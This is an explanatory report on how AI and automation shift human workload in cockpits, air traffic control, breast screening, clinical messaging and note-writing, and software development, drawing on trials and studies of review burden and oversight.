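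Periodically returning a task to the operator can help them spot the automation's failures, and this benefit doesn't depend on measuring load. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy progress report, describes an experiment in which software did one of three tasks for 40 minutes, people did all three for 10 minutes, and the software then took the task back for another 40. People became worse at spotting the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The 10 minutes of manual work restored their performance to its original level, but it declined again at about the same rate once the software took the task back. A timer could schedule these manual periods, which are similar to the hands-on period that Bainbridge recommended in each shift.

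### Knowing who has the task

When tasks move between the person and the machine, both may end up working on the same task, or each may leave it to the other.

Chu and Rouse dealt with this by having the computer signal which task it was about to start. Before starting on the navigation system, for example, it flashed "NAV" for four seconds so that the pilot could take the task instead. A steady, dimmer sign then showed that the computer was working on it. If the pilot was busy on another screen, the same message appeared in a corner of the display. The computer also monitored the keyboard and control stick to infer what the pilot was doing.

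When software and an operator share a single task, it is harder to make clear who handles what. In one of the Navy experiments, software handled some of the warnings on a monitoring panel and left the rest to the participant. This raised workload, as measured by the NASA-TLX. Participants who noticed a warning also had to decide whether it was theirs to handle, which may have taken more effort than responding to it.

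### Letting the operator decide

The operator could instead choose when to hand tasks over to the software, an approach researchers call adaptable automation. It needs no sensors, avoids unexpected takeovers, and keeps authority with the person responsible for the result. The operator also always knows which tasks the software is handling.

If operators have to hand over tasks themselves, they must notice that they are overloaded and then spend time delegating. Someone concentrating on an emergency may not think to ask for help until it is nearly over. Hinss and colleagues prefer automatic switching because they doubt that people can judge their own mental state accurately.

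Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tested both approaches with the same set of tasks. In one experiment, brain signals switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control, and in the other the participants switched it themselves. Those who switched it themselves reported a higher workload and were less aware of their instrument readings. This supports the objection that delegating is work, although the tasks were simple and the participants had no professional judgement about when help was useful.

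In hybrid systems, the software proposes a change and the operator accepts or refuses it. Asking for approval gives the operator another decision to make at a busy time. Software that acts unless the operator objects avoids this problem, but it has the same weakness as the Patriot missile system's veto.

### Recent designs and routine use

A European project called CODA combines these approaches in an assistant for air traffic controllers. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes. In the first, the assistant only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends actions and waits for confirmation. In the third, it starts actions itself, but the controller can veto them. The assistant chooses a mode based on the traffic, the amount of work and the controller's estimated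 readiness. It uses short-term predictions as well as current readings so that it can help before a peak.

CODA takes on only supporting tasks. Keeping aircraft apart is always the controller's job, so a mistaken takeover should do limited harm, but CODA can't relieve the controller of the most demanding decisions. The screen shows who has each task. The paper reports what expert controllers said in design workshops and does not measure whether CODA improves their work. Veyrié and colleagues describe CODA as an early exploration rather than a mature operational system.

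Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider body sensors impractical on submarines and propose using the submarine's own data to estimate how busy the operator watching for cyberattacks is. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as a high load. Software would then handle more of the minor security alerts, record them for later checks, and occasionally make the operator review some to stay in practice.

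Conklin and colleagues' proposal to use the submarine's data avoids the noise of brain signals, but it assumes that everyone on watch finds the same conditions equally demanding. An attacker might also choose to strike at a busy moment, so the system would lower its threshold for showing alerts whenever outside connections were open. The researchers have not yet tested whether the data can predict how well people review alerts.

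Almost 50 years after Chu and Rouse's experiment, adaptive allocation triggered by brain or heart signals still seems to be confined to simulators and prototypes. Simpler load-based rules are easier to deploy. For example, Zoox withdraws robotaxis when its remote staff are busy, although this reduces the work instead of giving some of it to software.

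## Clinics: AI that reads mammograms, drafts replies and writes notes

Clinics usually decide once which part of a job software will do, whereas adaptive systems move tasks back and forth during the work. The effect on workload depends heavily on which part the clinic chooses. In a Swedish breast screening trial, AI replaced the second of two radiologists for most women. When software drafts replies to patients or writes up their visits, the same clinician is still responsible for the document and has a draft to check.

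### One radiologist instead of two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because a single reader misses more cancers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study from 2025, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Many programmes don't have enough radiologists to read every mammogram twice.

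The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a way of using fewer radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to either the usual reading by two radiologists or screening supported by AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged about 1% of examinations as the riskiest, and readers were told to recall the women concerned for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

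Radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist finished reading and switched them on. The same 16 radiologists read images from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read.

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
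| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, including 76 more with cancer and only seven more without.

The last row of the table shows interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening. These figures took longest to obtain because the researchers had to follow the women for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening did not raise this rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the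 two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met that aim. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, but the trial doesn't support that claim, because the difference between 82 cases with AI and 93 without could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers found by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% without it. But although it found 76 more cancers, only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have appeared later or, in some cases, never caused trouble. Treating them adds work for the hospital, at least for now, and finding them early may not benefit every woman.

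### Why a whole step could go

In MASAI, the remaining radiologist did much the same job as before, looking at the images and deciding whether to recall the woman. For more than nine women in ten, the second radiologist never opened the examination, and because nobody had to check the software's score instead, the trial saved that whole reading. The added work was small by comparison. Radiologists looked at the software's marks on the riskier examinations and held 65 more consensus meetings, in which two radiologists reassess a difficult case together.

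Screening was unusual in having two people do the same task, so the programme could drop one and still have a human look at every mammogram.

Accurate software doesn't reduce the number of readings if the programme adds it to the existing process. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which AI read examinations alongside two radiologists and could send one to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had picked it out. Hernström and colleagues mention a Spanish study in which two radiologists read each examination with AI support. Cancer detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women, but the number of readings stayed the same.

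Other kinds of medical AI have added work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that used established workload or burnout questionnaires. In one, radiologists at a German hospital started using software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans. Their average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, but their NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly. In another, a children's emergency department introduced software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The alerts gave staff something more to assess without removing any other task, and NASA-TLX scores rose from 43 to 57.

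### What a count of readings leaves out

MASAI measured workload by counting readings and consensus meetings. It did not measure how long the readings took or how demanding radiologists found them, and the eliminated readings were probably easier than average.

Suppose that 7 of every 100 women have a high-risk score, close to the 7.2% in the trial, and that a radiologist spends two minutes on a high-risk examination and 30 seconds on any other. These times are invented. With two readers for everyone, the 200 readings take 121 minutes. With AI, only high-risk examinations get two readers, and the 107 readings take 74.5 minutes. Readings fall by 46.5%, but time falls by only 38%, and high-risk examinations now take up 38% of the time instead of 23%.

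A radiologist reading alone may also slow down, knowing that no colleague will catch a missed cancer. If radiologists spent 45 seconds instead of 30 on each examination they read alone, the time saved would drop to 19%. Some saving would probably remain, but 44% is better treated as an upper estimate of the work saved.

A radiologist's day would also have fewer easy images between the hard ones, like the clerk's day in the first section's example. That might be tiring or help people stay alert. The trial doesn't show which, and it didn't track what radiologists did with the time they saved. Jessie Gommers, who led the final analysis, suggests in AJMC's *Change is Coming* that they could turn to other clinical tasks and shorten waiting times. If hospitals do that, radiologists will be just as busy, with more varied and probably harder work.

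### When the software is wrong

Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know an examination is low-risk and look harder when they see a high score, but the same influence does harm when the score is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) showed that AI suggestions can strongly influence radiologists, even when the suggestions are wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

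A wrong grade doesn't always change what happens to the patient, and the radiologists were not making decisions about real patients. The software's suggestions were also wrong on 12 of the 40 test images, much more often than they should be in a working system. Still, a fall from 80% to 20% makes it hard to believe that a human reader is an independent check on the software.

The MASAI results partly address this concern. The trial compared whole screening arrangements, so its results already include any cancers that radiologists missed because of a reassuring score. The AI group still did better at screening and no worse afterwards, so the benefits outweighed any harm from wrong scores. Radiologists also often rejected the software's advice. They recalled only 38.9% of the women it flagged as extra high risk, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Reading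 the images before seeing the software's marks may have helped them judge independently.

An overall gain can still hide a loss for some patients. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI group and 40 in the other group. These numbers are too small to show a real difference, but a weakness in the software would produce this kind of gap. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and all but two of its radiologists had more than five years' screening experience. A programme that relied on newer readers would have less reason to expect the same result, especially if they had trained while seeing the AI's scores.

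### Drafted replies to patients

Patients can write to their doctors through online portals, and since 2023 some hospitals have used a language model to draft the replies. The clinician opens a message, reads the draft, and either edits it or writes a new reply.

The early studies found little or no time saved. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024) examined 10,679 replies by 122 physicians. Median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds a message among the 25 physicians who received drafts first, and from 21 to 22 seconds among 70 who had no drafts. Time spent replying did not change significantly, and replies got longer. A third group apparently got drafts one period later, but its reading time had already risen from 25 to 29 seconds before they arrived, so the drafts may not explain all of the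 first group's increase.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* adds that physicians in this study kept the pleasantries in the drafts but rewrote much of the substance. Some liked having a starting point and a warmer tone, while others found the drafts too nice and too quick to suggest a visit.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) compared clinicians before and during a five-week pilot at Stanford. The clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, and the time they spent reading, writing and replying did not change.

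Saving time is hard when clinicians use few of the drafts, because they also have to read the ones they reject. If drafts add d seconds of reading to every message and clinicians use a share p of them, each draft used must save at least d / p seconds of writing to break even. If drafts add five seconds and clinicians use one in five, each draft used must save 25 seconds, more than a third of the 70 seconds that physicians in the first study typically spent on a reply. These figures come from two different hospitals, so they only illustrate the problem.

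Using AI drafts more often has not reliably saved time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 2025 study at a non-English-speaking hospital, found that clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when they kept a good part of the draft, but they spent longer reading before they acted, so the total time was about the same. The newest overview, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026), covers 35 studies of AI drafts, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In real clinics, adoption was low, nearly every draft needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened.

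### Why a job can feel easier without getting shorter

In the Stanford pilot, physicians' average task load, measured with four questions based on the NASA-TLX, fell from 61.3 to 47.3, although they were no faster. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less taxing than writing. To write a reply, a physician has to decide what to say, find the words and strike a kind tone, perhaps dozens of times a day. A draft supplies the words and the tone, so the physician mainly has to make the medical judgement. That can reduce the workload that builds up over the day, even if each reply takes just as long.

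The favorable result could have other explanations. The pilot had no control group, the physicians knew they were trying a new tool, and 30% of them did not answer the second survey. Those who found the drafts a nuisance may have been less likely to answer.

Replies might also feel easier because physicians are thinking less about them. Gong and colleagues warn that readers can accept polished AI text without judging it critically. A physician who accepts a fluent but wrong paragraph will find the task easy, and the workload score will improve. None of the 21 studies in their review used an established questionnaire to measure the burden of checking AI output, so the evidence can't show whether replies feel easier because there is less work to do or because physicians are paying less attention.

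A randomised trial of note-writing software at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) makes it less likely that the missing control group explains everything. Physicians who had one of the two products saved no detectable time compared with colleagues who had neither, but their task load fell by about 40 points more on a 400-point scale. The physicians knew which group they were in, so enthusiasm for the tool could explain some of the difference in task load.

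### Notes written from the conversation

An AI scribe records a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. Scribes have saved much less time in real clinics than in simulations. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026) found that scribes cut documentation from 36.3% to 11.2% of the time in simulated primary care visits, although the visits did not get significantly shorter.

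The UCLA trial, which Lukac and colleagues (2025) report in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no scribe for two months. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians assigned to Nabla took 4 minutes 30 seconds to write a note before the trial and 3 minutes 49 seconds during it, a drop of 41 seconds. Physicians with no scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla itself saved about 23 seconds a note.

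Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If all of Nabla's benefit came from those visits, it saved well over a minute on each, and physicians might save more time by using it more often. But they may have been choosing the visits where it worked best.

A trial at the University of Wisconsin followed 66 practitioners for 24 weeks. All of them received the scribe, in three waves whose order was random, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the main results, and *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) adds details. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) describes a third trial, in which 160 volunteers at Duke University tried two products in turn.

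| Trial | Time on notes | Exhaustion or burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | 9.5% less per note | Possibly lower |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | No clear change | Lower |
| Afshar and Baumann | About 22 minutes less a day | Lower |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | One product saved 3 minutes a day more than the other | Lower with both, but no group without AI |

In the most striking result, from the Wisconsin trial, 56.1% of practitioners had high work exhaustion without the scribe, compared with 35.4% with it. The combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on the trial's five-point scale, while professional fulfilment rose too little to matter.

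Burnout seems to fall by more than the minutes saved would explain, though less reliably than these trials suggest. When Gong and colleagues pooled three studies, exhaustion fell by 0.35 points on average, but their estimate for a new clinic ranged from a fall of 1.03 to a rise of 0.33. Almost all the participants had volunteered early. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 pilot in one medical group, found no significant change in burnout. Most clinicians there reported saving hours a week outside clinic time, but computer logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, and only for those who used the scribe most.

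### Errors that only the clinician can find

Physicians in the UCLA trial said that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions and wrong pronouns. Their ratings include only the mistakes they noticed. The trial also recorded one mild safety event.

A physician can see a wrong pronoun in a draft note, but to find an omission they must remember what the patient said and notice that it is missing, just as the students in the air traffic control experiment had to spot a conflict that the software's log didn't show. Memory is best right after the visit, so it helps that scribes can let clinicians finish notes sooner. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) found that clinicians in 14 emergency departments finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted and 6 hours earlier for those they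 sent home. It also describes reviewing, editing and legally signing the drafts as a new responsibility.

Longer notes take more work to check. *For the record*, a 2026 review, found several studies in which clinicians spent less time on notes even though the notes had become longer. The next doctor to see the patient also has to read the extra text, and nobody subtracts that time from the time the scribe saves.

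Letting the software file notes without review could save a hospital far more, but justifying it would take a lot of evidence. MASAI let examinations go without a second reader, but a human still decided every case, and researchers could check the result by counting the cancers that turned up later. An unreviewed note would have no human check, and an omission may never come to light, or may do so only years later in another hospital.

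The Wisconsin team had a language model score the quality of 7,966 notes, and accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5. That is reassuring about the typical note, but an average can't show how many notes left out an allergy. Having clinicians compare a sample of notes with the recordings would give a better idea of whether lighter checking was safe, and for which kinds of visit. Software teams face a similar choice about how closely to check AI-written code.

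### Where the saved time went

The largest study so far suggests that clinicians used only a little of the time saved by AI scribes to see more patients. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* (2026) describes a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,770 who did not, at five US institutions. Adopters spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation and 13 minutes less a day on the health record overall. They saw half a patient more per week. If a visit takes 30 minutes, the extra half visit uses 15 of the 65 minutes saved on the health record over five days.

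The rest did not clearly become free time, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they used the record outside working hours. The Duke trial also found after-hours use largely unchanged. In Wisconsin, after-hours work seemed to fall by half an hour a day, but without the most extreme 3% of observations the estimate was 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports a more favourable result. After-hours work on records at the US hospital group fell by up to 16.6%, although an "up to" figure describes only the group that gained most.

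Clinicians probably spent some of the saved time with the patient. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers with stopwatches followed nine clinicians through 169 consultations in Singapore. With a scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes per patient instead of 5.3, and clinicians made eye contact with the patient for 77% of the consultation instead of 70%. The total time per patient did not change significantly. This would help explain why clinicians feel better without going home earlier, because listening to a patient and typing are competing tasks. Both the observers and the clinicians knew when the scribe was in use, and the clinicians may have deliberately looked up more.

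Managers may fill the time that scribes save with more appointments. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025), a before-and-after study at six health systems, found that clinicians with scribes were more willing to agree that they could fit in another patient if the need was urgent. If a clinic booked more patients as a result, its clinicians would replace note-writing with more consultations, each with its own decisions, follow-up and draft note to check.

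In Wisconsin, part of the saving went to the health system's budget. As the software spread, the number of its clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. The software took over those scribes' work, but the clinicians still had to check a draft, as they had before.

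## Software development: writing less code and checking more

Software engineers at the leading AI laboratories now have AI write most of their code, whereas clinicians who use AI scribes still see the patients themselves. The engineers decide what to build, instruct coding agents (AI systems that write, run and revise code by themselves) and review the results. According to Infobae, Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, and that human developers then review this code.

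Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. How much help agents need depends on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

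According to Anthropic's filing, the daily code contributed per engineer is more than 45 times the 2024 level. At that rate, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500, which would take seven and a half hours to read at ten lines a minute. Engineers in that position can't read everything closely and still have time to direct the agents.

### A company that ordered twice the output

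In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their output within 12 months by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

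The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The immediate gain was about 12%, and the rest came as developers used the tools more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Estimates of the average gain from other methods range from 14% to 42%.

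The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target gave the developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But AI can write wordy code, so more lines don't prove that the developers accomplished more, and the researchers didn't measure the value of the added code.

The company is also close to a best case. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and average monthly spending per developer on one of them rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. The gains were much larger in newer projects (44%) than in those begun before 2022, where the estimated gain was 12% and could have been due to chance.

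### What happened to review

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The company coped mainly by changing who did the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
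| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests grew so much, these percentages understate the increase in unreviewed ones. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. A later period of the same length produced 310, of which about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase.

The doubled load per reviewer, however, overstates how much more people reviewed, because it includes pull requests that no person looked at. If the percentages in the table apply to the same periods, each reviewer had about 60% more to review. Most of the increase was in approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved twice as many as before. A silent approval can follow a careful reading of good code or a quick glance, and the company's records don't show which. In their study,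 He and colleagues also didn't ask reviewers about their mental workload.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than others of the same size by the same developer in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The 20% is elapsed time, which includes hours when the pull request was waiting in a queue, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20% more effort.

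Letting some pull requests skip human review shortened the wait only for those pull requests. Before the surge, 90% of merged pull requests with human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious failures. But a revert requires someone to notice a problem and decide to undo the change, so the measure doesn't capture hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The estimated number of reverts per developer also rose by a factor of 1.4, so people had more failures to deal with even though the share fell.

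### Why faster coding produces few extra releases

If a team of five developers has 40 working hours a day, and each change takes three hours to write and one to review, the team can finish ten changes a day. If AI cuts the writing time to one hour, the team can finish 20. Writing is then three times as fast, but output only doubles, and review grows from a quarter of the team's time to half.

The gain is much smaller if only two people know the code well enough to review it. If they can spare 12 hours a day between them for review, the team can finish only 12 changes a day, however fast the others write. If AI-written changes also take 20% longer to review, the limit drops to 10, and the team finishes no more than it did before.

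Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) looked for this kind of limit among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, usually smaller than a pull request, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

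| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

Adding up each row gives the study's headline figures of about 180% more commits and 30% more releases. These totals combine separate estimates for different groups of developers. The release total leaves out agents working alone, which can't publish releases. If those agents are left out of the commit total too, the increase in commits is 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases.

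Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They fitted it to the autocomplete results, since autocomplete directly speeds up only the first stage. If one stage's output is multiplied by A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75 / A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

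In the model, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 43%. Even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 59%, because someone still has to assemble and check the code. The researchers call the model highly stylised and chose its two parameters to match a single set of results, so it is more useful for showing how a limit arises than for predicting a particular team's output.

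Other explanations could account for part of the gap. AI writes wordy code, which inflates line counts but doesn't easily explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Developers might also split the same work into more commits, which would widen that gap, but lines per commit did not fall. People may also adopt AI just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked this with GitHub Pro, a paid subscription that had no AI features, and found no lasting increase in commits.

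Releases also vary in size. A team that publishes a new version every second Friday will make the same number of releases even if each contains twice as many features. Releases rose gradually after adoption, so some of the gain may have come after the study's 30 weeks. The small rise in releases is consistent with slow human review, but Demirer and colleagues did not measure review time. He and colleagues provide more direct evidence that reviewers fell behind, though it comes from one company.

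Even finished software may go unused. Before the surge, Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month; in April 2026 it gained about 100,000. New apps from 2025 received no more ratings in total, a rough guide to use, than those from 2024. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had no time to discover them.

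### Why developers misjudge the time they save

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about the trial, notes that the developers still thought AI had made them faster. Physicians with AI-drafted replies also found the job easier without finishing sooner, so people may judge time partly by effort.

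The tools have improved greatly since the original trial, so its results are no guide to how they perform now. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for those ten and an estimated 4% less for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals included no change.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

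An experiment can miss most of the benefit if developers withhold the tasks that AI shortens most. Suppose that, of 100 equally long tasks, AI shortens 70 by 10% and 30 by 80%. The average saving is 31%, but without those 30 tasks the measured saving is only 10%.

The method also depended on developers recording how long each task took, which became difficult when they worked on something else while an agent was running. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer gives it ten minutes of attention, the task took either an hour or ten minutes, depending on what the researcher wants to know. Mental workload depends more on those ten minutes and on what the developer did during the other fifty.

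METR is therefore considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, tasks chosen by the researchers, and trials in which each person uses AI for every task or for none. The last option would keep participants from withholding tasks, but it would probably drive away even more of the people who dislike working without AI.

Surveys avoid that problem, but people's estimates may still be wrong. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of how much the value of their work had increased ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

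### What makes review demanding

Someone who writes code by hand remembers which approaches they rejected and which parts they were unsure about. A colleague reviewing the code lacks that memory but can ask. When an agent writes the code, the developer who submits it may not know the answers either, so both the developer and the reviewer have to work out from the code why it does what it does. The agent can explain the code, but then someone has to check the explanation.

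Developers check the agent's work before they open a pull request, so a study that times only a colleague's review will miss part of the added work.

Large changes make review harder. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written pull request had 66 lines after the order to double output, compared with 41 for other pull requests. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes spending days on a feature that ended in an enormous pull request, and concludes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Review effort can grow faster than the number of lines, because a reviewer also has to consider how the parts affect one another. For example, doubling the number of functions from four to eight raises the number of pairs that might interact from six to 28.

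A developer who runs several agents at once also spends time switching between them. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its output takes 10 minutes to check, one developer can run three agents, according to the fan-out formula for drones. If the developer needs another five minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the number drops to two.

More capable agents don't necessarily let a developer run more of them at once. A drone that can fly unaided for twice as long needs help half as often, but a coding agent that works for twice as long may also produce twice as much code to check. If each agent works for 40 minutes and its code takes 20 minutes to check, the developer can still run only three. The number rises only if each minute of an agent's work needs less checking.

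### Reducing the work of review

Automated tests run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. They can check thousands of cases without taking up a reviewer's attention, and they are good at detecting when a change breaks something that used to work. They are less reliable when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. If a shop wants a discount for orders over £100, and an agent takes this to include orders of exactly £100, its code and its test will both contain the mistake, and the test will pass. One of the online discussions collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is about how to avoid "fake confidence" in this situation. A person could write or check the tests for the most important rules, which is usually less work than reading all the code. None of the studies above measures how much review time tests alone save.

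More evidence supports AI reviewers. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests they checked rose from a fifth to more than four-fifths, and reverts did not become more common. The company also changed its approval rules in the same period, so the steady revert rate can't be attributed entirely to the AI reviewers. They also gave people more to read, since review software wrote about half of all comments on pull requests.

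The value of an AI reviewer depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose a human reviewer catches 60% of serious defects and an AI reviewer catches 80%. If their misses are independent, 8% of the defects get past both. With the AI reviewer alone, 20% get through, compared with 40% for the human alone. But an AI reviewer that tends to miss the errors the coding AI makes might catch far fewer than 80%. A company could test this by planting known defects and counting how many each kind of reviewer finds.

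Smaller changes should be easier to understand, but they won't remove all the delay. AI-written pull requests took longer even when He and colleagues compared them with others of the same size. Splitting a feature into ten parts also means ten reviews, and a reviewer who sees only one part may miss a problem in how the parts fit together.

A limit on unreviewed work would stop developers from starting new changes when too many are waiting. If the five-person team can write 20 changes a day but review only 12, the queue grows by eight a day. After 20 working days, 160 changes are waiting, which is more than 13 days of review. A limit of 24 would keep the wait to about two days. The team wouldn't finish more changes because of the limit, but the other three developers would have a reason to learn the code well enough to share the reviewing. Managers may dislike seeing agents idle, especially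 if they have set an output target. The case for this limit is based on arithmetic and still needs to be tested in a real team.

MIT Sloan reports the researchers' view that AI's effect on productivity depends on whether it also eases the stages after the one it speeds up. One way to ease them is to match the amount of review to the risk. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output, and track the code that people no longer read. The Swedish screening programme similarly kept two radiologists for the riskiest mammograms, although a person still looked at every image.

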